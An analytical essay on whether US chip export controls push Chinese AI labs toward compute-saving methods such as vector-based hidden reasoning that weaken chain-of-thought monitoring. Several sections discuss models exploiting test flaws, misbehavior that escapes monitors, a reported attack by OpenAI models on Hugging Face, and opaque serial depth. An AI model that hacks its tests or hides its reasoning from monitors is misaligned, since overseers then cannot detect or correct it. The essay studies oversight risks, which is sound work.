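# Do compute export controls push AI developers toward efficient but less interpretable methods?

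## What is being claimed, and what would show it to be true?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Developers need these chips to train and run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers with too few chips run short of computing power, or compute, and look for ways to use less of it. One safety worry is that some of those ways may make it harder for people to check what a model is doing. The controls would then be pushing part of the AI industry toward systems that humans understand less well.

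A hypothetical example, with illustrative figures, shows what the claim means. A laboratory cannot buy enough chips. Its best model handles hard problems by writing out 10,000 words of reasoning before it answers, and every word uses compute. The laboratory's engineers rebuild the model to do the same work in a few hundred steps, each of which passes on a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) instead of a word. The model now uses much less compute, but the safety team, which used to search the written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage, has only lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

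The claim combines two arguments that are usually made separately. Analysts of chip policy, such as the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, argue that chip scarcity has pushed Chinese labs toward efficiency. AI safety researchers fear that competition will lead companies to give up readable reasoning for better performance. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains this possibility for general readers. "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning that stays inside the model in a form people cannot reliably understand.

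### How a language model spends compute

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and 10,000 English words come to about 13,000 tokens. To produce a new token, the model runs its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long vectors by multiplication and addition. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next run. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is. The Poggio Lab at MIT points out that "what's 2+2" goes through as many layers as a 30-by-30 maze.

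In each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. For each later token, the layer compares that token with the earlier keys to find which parts of the text matter, then mixes in the matching values. The software stores the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with every token, so long reasoning uses memory as well as arithmetic. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), reading a prompt is typically limited by a chip's arithmetic, while writing output is limited by its memory, and chipmakers have been improving arithmetic faster than memory bandwidth. Written reasoning is output, so it depends more on the part of the chip that is improving more slowly.

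Developers use compute for pretraining, then post-training, then inference. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training for reasoning models relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference is the everyday running of the finished model. Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, according to the essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, but xAI's announcement of its Grok 4 model seemed to imply that the two had become equal. Long reasoning uses compute in reinforcement learning as well as in inference, since the model has to write out its attempts.

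By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, the 13,000 tokens of reasoning in the example take about 10^15 operations. Three hundred vector steps of the same size would take about 2.4 × 10^13, or roughly one-fortieth as many. That saving gives developers a reason to prefer vector steps, provided the shorter process really does the same work.

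### Why developers read the reasoning

A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass. Developers therefore let models write down intermediate results and use them as input for the next step, as a person uses scratch paper. They introduced this text, called the chain of thought, to improve answers, and its value for oversight was a by-product.

The standard case for that value comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, writing as individuals. Their central argument is structural. Inside a transformer, information moves only up the stack. A layer can use the KV cache to draw on what lower layers made of earlier tokens, but whatever the top layer works out can get back to the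 bottom only as a written token. A model with 60 layers thus has 60 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it must write something. If it writes 13,000 tokens, it can string together up to 780,000. (A token is also a narrow channel: a choice among 130,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can hold. Hence the interest in vectors.)

On hard enough tasks, then, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand this text, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as humans do. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to, which helps an overseer, but the overseer can't rely on it doing so.

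Monitoring chains of thought has caught a good deal of misbehavior. When models exploited flaws in their tests or manipulated data, their reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". After OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had few other ways to work out what had happened, as the policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. But Korbak and colleagues concede that monitoring can miss misbehavior, because a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere in the model, and because some harmful acts need little reasoning at all.

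They also list ways in which developers could lose this tool. Two of these, training a model to keep its chain of thought short and adopting new architectures that reason in vectors, save compute, so export controls could encourage them. Another is that models may drift from legible language as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Scaling up takes more compute, so a shortage caused by export controls would instead slow that drift.

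### Three meanings of "less interpretable"

"Less interpretable" can mean that a model's chain of thought has become harder to read. This reduces the model's monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines as how well an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of evidence: internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), the chain of thought, outward actions, and messages between AI systems. But *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report which that paper summarizes, calls the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available.

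"Less interpretable" can also mean that a model's internal states have become harder to decode. Researchers use "interpretability" to mean how well humans can work out what those states and the model's computations mean. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun to use linear probes, simple detectors that look for one property in a model's activations, in some commercial products, but that more advanced methods are still too immature for broad safety-critical use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reaches a similar judgement in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It recommends that, other things equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer comparable insight.

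"Less interpretable" can also mean that outsiders have less access to the model. Some developers publish a model's parameters (open weights) for anyone to download, run and study, while others offer the model only as a service.

Models are often interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. A closed model may write clear reasoning that only its developer sees. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought because it fears that publication would pressure developers to tidy them up. An open-weight model that reasoned in vectors would be harder to read, but outside researchers could examine its internals more easily than those of a closed model. This matters for the claim because several of the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their weights. The worry about export controls is mostly about the readable chain of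 thought, so evidence about the other two meanings should not be treated as evidence about that one.

### Four links

The claim is a chain of four causal steps: export controls cause a shortage of compute, the shortage leads developers to look for ways to use less of it, this search favours certain techniques, and those techniques weaken oversight. Any step can fail even if the others hold. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%.

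Whether the controls cause a shortage depends on how much compute developers can rent, stockpile or buy domestically, and on whether a lack of money would have limited them anyway. It also matters whether they are short of compute for training or for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, about a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, argued that the controls restricted inference far less than training. A developer with too few chips for pretraining but enough for inference has less reason to reduce its models' written reasoning.

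Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention that aims to save a scarce input. The Internet Governance Project reports that, according to a researcher who has worked in both American and Chinese laboratories, the American ones have plenty of chips and put scaling first, while the Chinese ones have shifted their focus to performance per chip. This is one person's impression, though a plausible one. A developer short of compute can also respond without inventing anything, by training smaller models, releasing them less often or copying other people's methods.

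The link from invention to less interpretable techniques looks weaker. Many of the known ways to save compute leave the chain of thought in text. Brookings, the Washington think tank, points to quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, and Moonshot AI built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run at 4 bits from the start. Mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks run for each token, also saves compute, and the Frontier Model Forum groups it with the architectures that still cannot do long reasoning without writing it out. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that architectures that reason in vectors instead of text are at a heavy disadvantage when most of the compute goes to pretraining. If that is right, a laboratory short of training compute has a reason to avoid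 the technique that the claim predicts it will adopt.

Even a developer who did adopt hidden reasoning might not lose all oversight. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in text with models that reason in vectors, on mathematics and question answering. It finds that the vector models are not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the result depends on the task and the monitor. Those tasks are very different from an agent hiding sabotage, so how much oversight would remain in that case is still an open question.

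### The developer that never faced controls

The effect of the controls on a Chinese developer is the difference between how hard its models are to oversee and how hard they would have been if the United States had never restricted chips. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions, the usual approach is to compare Chinese developers with a group that the restrictions spared, here mainly American developers. The estimated effect is the change among Chinese developers minus the change among American developers over the same years. If both groups moved away from readable reasoning by the same amount, the estimate is zero, even if that amount is large.

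OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows why the subtraction is necessary. Astra uses "recurrent depth", which runs part of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more work before writing anything. Kahn reports that this can reduce the computing power each prompt requires, but that some of the reasoning never appears in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that the model still writes down much of its reasoning. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also signed the 2025 paper asking developers to weigh such choices carefully. No export control limits OpenAI's supply of chips, but if DeepSeek had released the same design that month, many observers would have attributed it to the chip shortage.

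Models also appear to be getting harder to monitor for reasons that need not involve export controls. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. They expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

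American developers are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese developers without export controls. They have more money and generally more chips, and they serve different customers. They also want to save compute, because businesses complain about the price of the best models. Copying is probably the most awkward problem. Suppose the controls drove a Chinese laboratory to invent a way of reasoning in vectors, the laboratory published it, and American companies adopted it. Both groups would change together, so comparing them would show no difference even if the controls had a large effect. Dates of first publication and first use can help detect this. It can also help to compare one developer before and after the rules tighten, to compare Chinese developers with many chips to those with few, or to use small companies elsewhere that lack compute only because they lack money as a comparison group.

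### Evidence for and against

The most direct support would be a statement from a constrained developer, in a technical report or by its engineers, that it shortened or hid its models' reasoning because it lacked chips. Saying that it wanted efficiency would not be enough, since all developers want that. The case would be stronger if developers adopted these methods soon after export controls tightened, and if those with the worst chip shortages adopted them most extensively.

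The claim would also require a gap between constrained and unconstrained developers on some measure that fits both. One candidate is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that an analyst can calculate from a model's architecture, training recipe and deployment set-up, even before training begins. Across open-weight models, it has grown slowly in recent years and mostly tracks the number of layers. This is mild evidence against a rush into hidden reasoning among developers who publish their weights. However, the measure is designed not to respond to ordinary post-training, so it would not detect a model that had merely learned to write less.

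Most of the necessary facts about closed models are unavailable. OpenAI is the only source for its figure for Astra. Redwood Research (2026), a non-profit AI safety group, has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication between agents. Without such disclosures, comparing Chinese developers with American ones means comparing published designs with press reports.

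The claim would be weaker if American developers had adopted the same opaque methods as early as Chinese developers, without borrowing them, or if Chinese developers had saved compute almost entirely through techniques that leave the written reasoning intact. It would also be weaker if monitors caught as much misconduct in the more efficient models as in the ones they replaced. Perhaps the strongest evidence against it would be that Chinese laboratories, while short of chips, chose to devote more of their compute to longer chains of thought, because they would then be using scarce compute to produce readable reasoning instead of giving up that reasoning to save compute.

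## How much computing power have the controls taken from Chinese developers?

Before October 2022, Chinese developers could buy the same chips as their American rivals, and Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, has changed the limits on chip exports several times. Each version allowed a different kind of chip to be sold, which made a different resource scarce.

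Chips differ in arithmetic speed (how many operations they do per second), link speed (how fast they exchange data with other chips) and memory bandwidth (how fast they read their own memory). Link speed matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model writes a long answer, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters and the KV cache for every token.

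### What each rule limited

The rule of October 7, 2022 blocked chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed. US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that stayed under one of the thresholds, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study that draws on government and industry sources. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on A100s, then its leading model, to slow their links without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold them as the A800. The H800, made from the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

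According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the next year. These chips were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. The shortfall for Chinese developers that year was in link speed, and DeepSeek's engineers designed their training methods around the H800's slow links.

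Former members of the government told CSIS that officials understood the problem by December 2022. BIS did not fix it until October 2023, when a new rule set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but a great deal of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of only 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving a finished model.

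For about 18 months, the controls made arithmetic throughput scarce but left memory bandwidth fairly easy to get. This gave developers more reason to economize on pretraining than on chains of thought, which counts against the claim that the controls discourage written reasoning.

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips. In April 2025, it began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The US government agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

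In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS began reviewing licences case by case in January 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this could let in up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year, if all the orders went through (IFP, 2026). Not all of them did, and only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Some of the shortfall may be Beijing's choice, since it wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips. That part is not a direct effect of American controls, though Beijing might care less about self-reliance if the United States had never imposed them.

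Throughout these years Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips, as long as the chips stayed abroad and belonged to a company without a Chinese parent. An interim final rule from BIS ended this on November 19, 2026, at least on paper. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule applies worldwide. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

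"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Operators have to combine the totals of data centres that work together. A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough computing power for small experiments, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

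### How much compute Chinese developers have

Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026 adds up four sources:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many early A100s went to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | How much smuggling nobody detected |
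| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | How the chips convert to H100s |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Who rents from cloud companies |

China's total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the worldwide total, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their workloads and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

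*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses an older data set, similarly found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China had 15%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity and classify machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance uses doesn't count as Chinese.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, inside one data centre, and it matters little if the engineers are 3,000 kilometres away. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. If the rented chips are good for training, they were probably the most valuable part of the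 total, since many are newer models than China could buy.

The total also doesn't show differences in quality, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out in reply to Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang. Huang had argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because AI is a parallel problem, so developers can make up for weak chips by using four or ten times as many. His argument depends on China being able to make that many chips.

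Domestic production can't yet replace the Nvidia chips that the controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. Huawei also lags in concentrating computing power at a single site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

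Even this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and Korean memory, which the company had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei is already designing around the memory shortage. Half of its 2026 chips are a version called the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM and has less than half the bandwidth of the version that does. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, and Huawei saves its HBM for chips that generate output. In the H20 years, Chinese developers had bandwidth but lacked arithmetic capacity. Those who move to Huawei's chips will be short of both, and the memory shortage limits how many good chips they can get. They will have a reason they didn't have in 2024 to generate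 fewer tokens.

### How much is smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up the chips that court cases and press investigations reported missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the paper puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

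The known cases are also uncertain. About 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in these cases come from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 audit Nvidia could find only 86,000. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model accounts for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

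SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives a much larger figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The number comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip goes, which outsiders can't check.

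In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure and published some of the evidence. China records imports by the country that made them, whereas Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to, so a server sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in China's data as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as a sale to Malaysia. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers, which are legal, fall under the same customs code, but the units that come through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

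Epoch AI found a similar but smaller gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This makes the method credible but doesn't establish the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a $400,000 unit is a server with eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate, 220,000 chips would need about 330 megawatts, or somewhat more for newer models, which is between a fifth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes that only SemiAnalysis's private data show.

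It is also hard to convert 1.5 gigawatts into compute. At the Colossus ratio it would power about a million H100-class chips, which is within Epoch AI's range even before adding the smuggling of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives the higher number in its title. If all of those were B200s, which are newer and have 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, they would equal 3.75 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's compute. About a million seems the safer estimate. Substituting it for ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises China's total from 2.8 million to about 3.4 million.

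In the cases that Epoch AI collected, smuggled chips resold for about 1.3 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers get no service from Nvidia if something breaks. For a company that can find a dealer, the controls have therefore worked more like a heavy tax than a ban. The markup seems to be rising. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

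### What the laboratories say and do

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. This is fairly direct evidence that the controls, and not just a lack of funds, held DeepSeek back. But DeepSeek is unusual because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. Most Chinese start-ups would probably have complained about money as well as chips.

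DeepSeek seems to have been short of compute for experiments rather than for its final training run. It reports training V3, the base model for the R1 model that made it famous in January 2025, in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer own at least 10,000 H800s, along with 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and their old A100s. On 10,000 H800s, the V3 run would take about 12 days, so DeepSeek had enough chips to train the model it released. The larger need is for experiments, the many trial runs in which researchers find out what works before they commit to a big one. Liang said in 2023 that High-Flyer had always bought as much computing power as possible because it wanted to run larger experiments.

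The shortage may have reached users by late 2026. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) cites Chinese reports from November that DeepSeek had placed new limits on free users. The company capped their daily use and the length of their inputs, and cut off long conversations. Long conversations need a large KV cache, so the limits look like an attempt to save memory. They don't prove that the controls caused a shortage, since any company with more free users than it can serve may ration their use. Lim does not report that DeepSeek shortened the model's reasoning.

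Moonshot AI depends more visibly on foreign chips. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China that are owned by a drone distributor, which got them through a firm belonging to an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter American restrictions were curbing access to chips in the short term, which could slow Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories.

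### How tight was the limit, and how tight is it now?

The gap between American and Chinese computing power overstates the effect of the controls, because American companies are richer and would own more chips anyway. The controls' effect is the amount of compute that Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nobody has a good estimate of that amount, but it could easily be large. If Chinese companies bought even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain 2.3 million H100-equivalents in a year, nearly as much as they had in total in the spring.

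From 2023 to 2025, the controls reduced Chinese developers' access to computing power but did not cut it off. A well-funded laboratory could still train a model like those DeepSeek released, first on H800s and then on rented or smuggled chips. The controls probably restricted the number and size of experiments, and they put the largest training runs out of reach for most developers. They limited computing power for serving users only loosely until April 2025, because developers could buy H20s, and more tightly afterwards.

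The November 2026 rule could change this substantially. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third, and growth would suffer more. Before the rule, the *South China Morning Post* expected the foreign compute that China rents to rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios from the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares compute in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. If Washington enforces the rule firmly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the American advantage in 2027 is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030 it could be 17 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own production.

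Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between strict enforcement and deal-making is more likely. Smuggled chips already in China will keep working. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Nvidia has moved faster than the government. Downing reported on November 9 that the company was requiring its overseas partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. Even so, as of early December 2026, the severe shortage is mostly a forecast.

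Chinese developers planned, trained and released nearly all their current models while they could still rent computing power abroad, and many of those models date from when they could also buy H800s or H20s. Any scarcity that shaped their design was milder than it is under the new rule, and memory bandwidth was for a long time the easiest resource to get. Models designed under the new rule will not appear until 2027.

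## When would a shortage of compute make readable reasoning worth cutting?

Economic theory offers some guidance on how hard a developer short of chips will look for ways to save compute. Whether the developer gives up readable reasoning depends separately on how the compute saved compares with the disadvantages of losing that readability.

### From Hicks to Acemoglu

In his lecture notes *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2007) traces the theory of induced innovation to the British economist John Hicks. Hicks wrote in 1932 that changes in the relative prices of inputs spur invention, particularly invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". The theory implies that if export controls make compute expensive, Chinese developers would invent ways to use less of it.

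Hicks considered only prices. Acemoglu (2002) added the size of the market. An invention that makes every chip 10% more productive is worth more where there are many chips, so inventors also have a reason to work on inputs that are plentiful. Scarcity raises the price of compute but shrinks the market for inventions that use it. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. In the long run, Acemoglu's model gives:

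A_Z/A_L = η^σ (Z/L)^(σ−1)

Here Z is the supply of compute and L is the supply of researchers' labour. A_Z measures how productive technology makes each unit of compute, so doubling A_Z has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A_L is the same measure for labour. The parameter η is how much progress a dollar of research buys on the compute side, relative to the labour side. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ, and this version of the model gives both inputs equal weight. The ratio of research spending on the compute side to spending on the labour side is proportional to A_Z/A_L, so A_Z/A_L also measures relative research effort.

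Suppose compute halves and labour stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.5^(−0.5), or 1.41, so the relative effort to save compute rises by about 41%. If σ is 2, the factor is 0.5^1, and the effort falls by half. When researchers are a poor replacement for chips, the price of compute rises so much that total spending on it goes up, and inventors put more effort into saving it. When researchers are a good replacement, companies hire more of them and compute matters less.

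The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a simpler version of the model, research gets more expensive as technology advances. If the cost of research rises with the square of the technology level, the same halving with σ at 0.5 raises the ratio by only 26%.

The theory also implies that a compute shortage would draw a strong response mainly from laboratories that invent for their own use. Someone who invents for the world market faces the world's supply of chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about a seventh of that supply. Halving China's compute would reduce the world's by 7% and, with σ at 0.5, raise the effort to save compute by about 4%.

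### Can researchers stand in for chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses estimates of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

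Because larger models need larger experiments, they then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of by raw operations. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

That second figure rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, so the result mostly reflects how headcounts changed. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Both estimates also use market rental prices, which understate the value of compute to DeepSeek if it couldn't get as many chips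 as it wanted at those prices.

Others have borrowed a number. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research and cited 0.7, the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The formula gives very different answers for these values:

| Elasticity σ | Basis | Relative effort to save compute after compute halves |
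|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (rounded) | Doubles |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | Rises by 23% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | Falls by 67% |

The disagreement continues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both treat a strong need for experimental compute as a possibility. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* questions whether a constant elasticity correctly describes AI research. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that more thinking could get significantly more out of the same compute. An elasticity below 1 seems more plausible for a laboratory that needs large experiments, as DeepSeek apparently does, but the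 evidence is thin.

A shortage could also reduce all kinds of invention, because researchers need chips to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half could have been developed with eight H100s. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so the real requirements were probably higher. Barnett thinks that tight limits could move researchers toward innovations that take less compute to develop and that work well in systems trained with less compute. Hidden reasoning is a poor fit for those conditions if it takes more compute to train.

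### When hidden reasoning pays

A simple inequality shows when a developer would replace written reasoning with hidden reasoning of the same quality. It is only an illustration, with assumed numbers, and doesn't come from the economic literature. The developer switches when:

λ[(n − k)·c·Q − ΔT] > F + R

- λ is the scarcity value of compute, in dollars per operation. It rises when chips become harder to get.
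- n is the number of written tokens per task, and k is the number of hidden steps that replace them.
- c is the compute that each step takes.
- Q is the number of tasks the model performs before the developer retires it.
- ΔT is the extra compute needed to train a model that reasons in hidden steps.
- F is the engineering cost of the change.
- R is the value the developer places on readable reasoning.

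DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so a step takes about 98 billion operations. If 2,000 hidden steps replace 10,000 tokens, each task takes 7.8 × 10^14 fewer operations. If the extra training takes 10^24 operations, the switch breaks even on compute after about 1.3 billion tasks.

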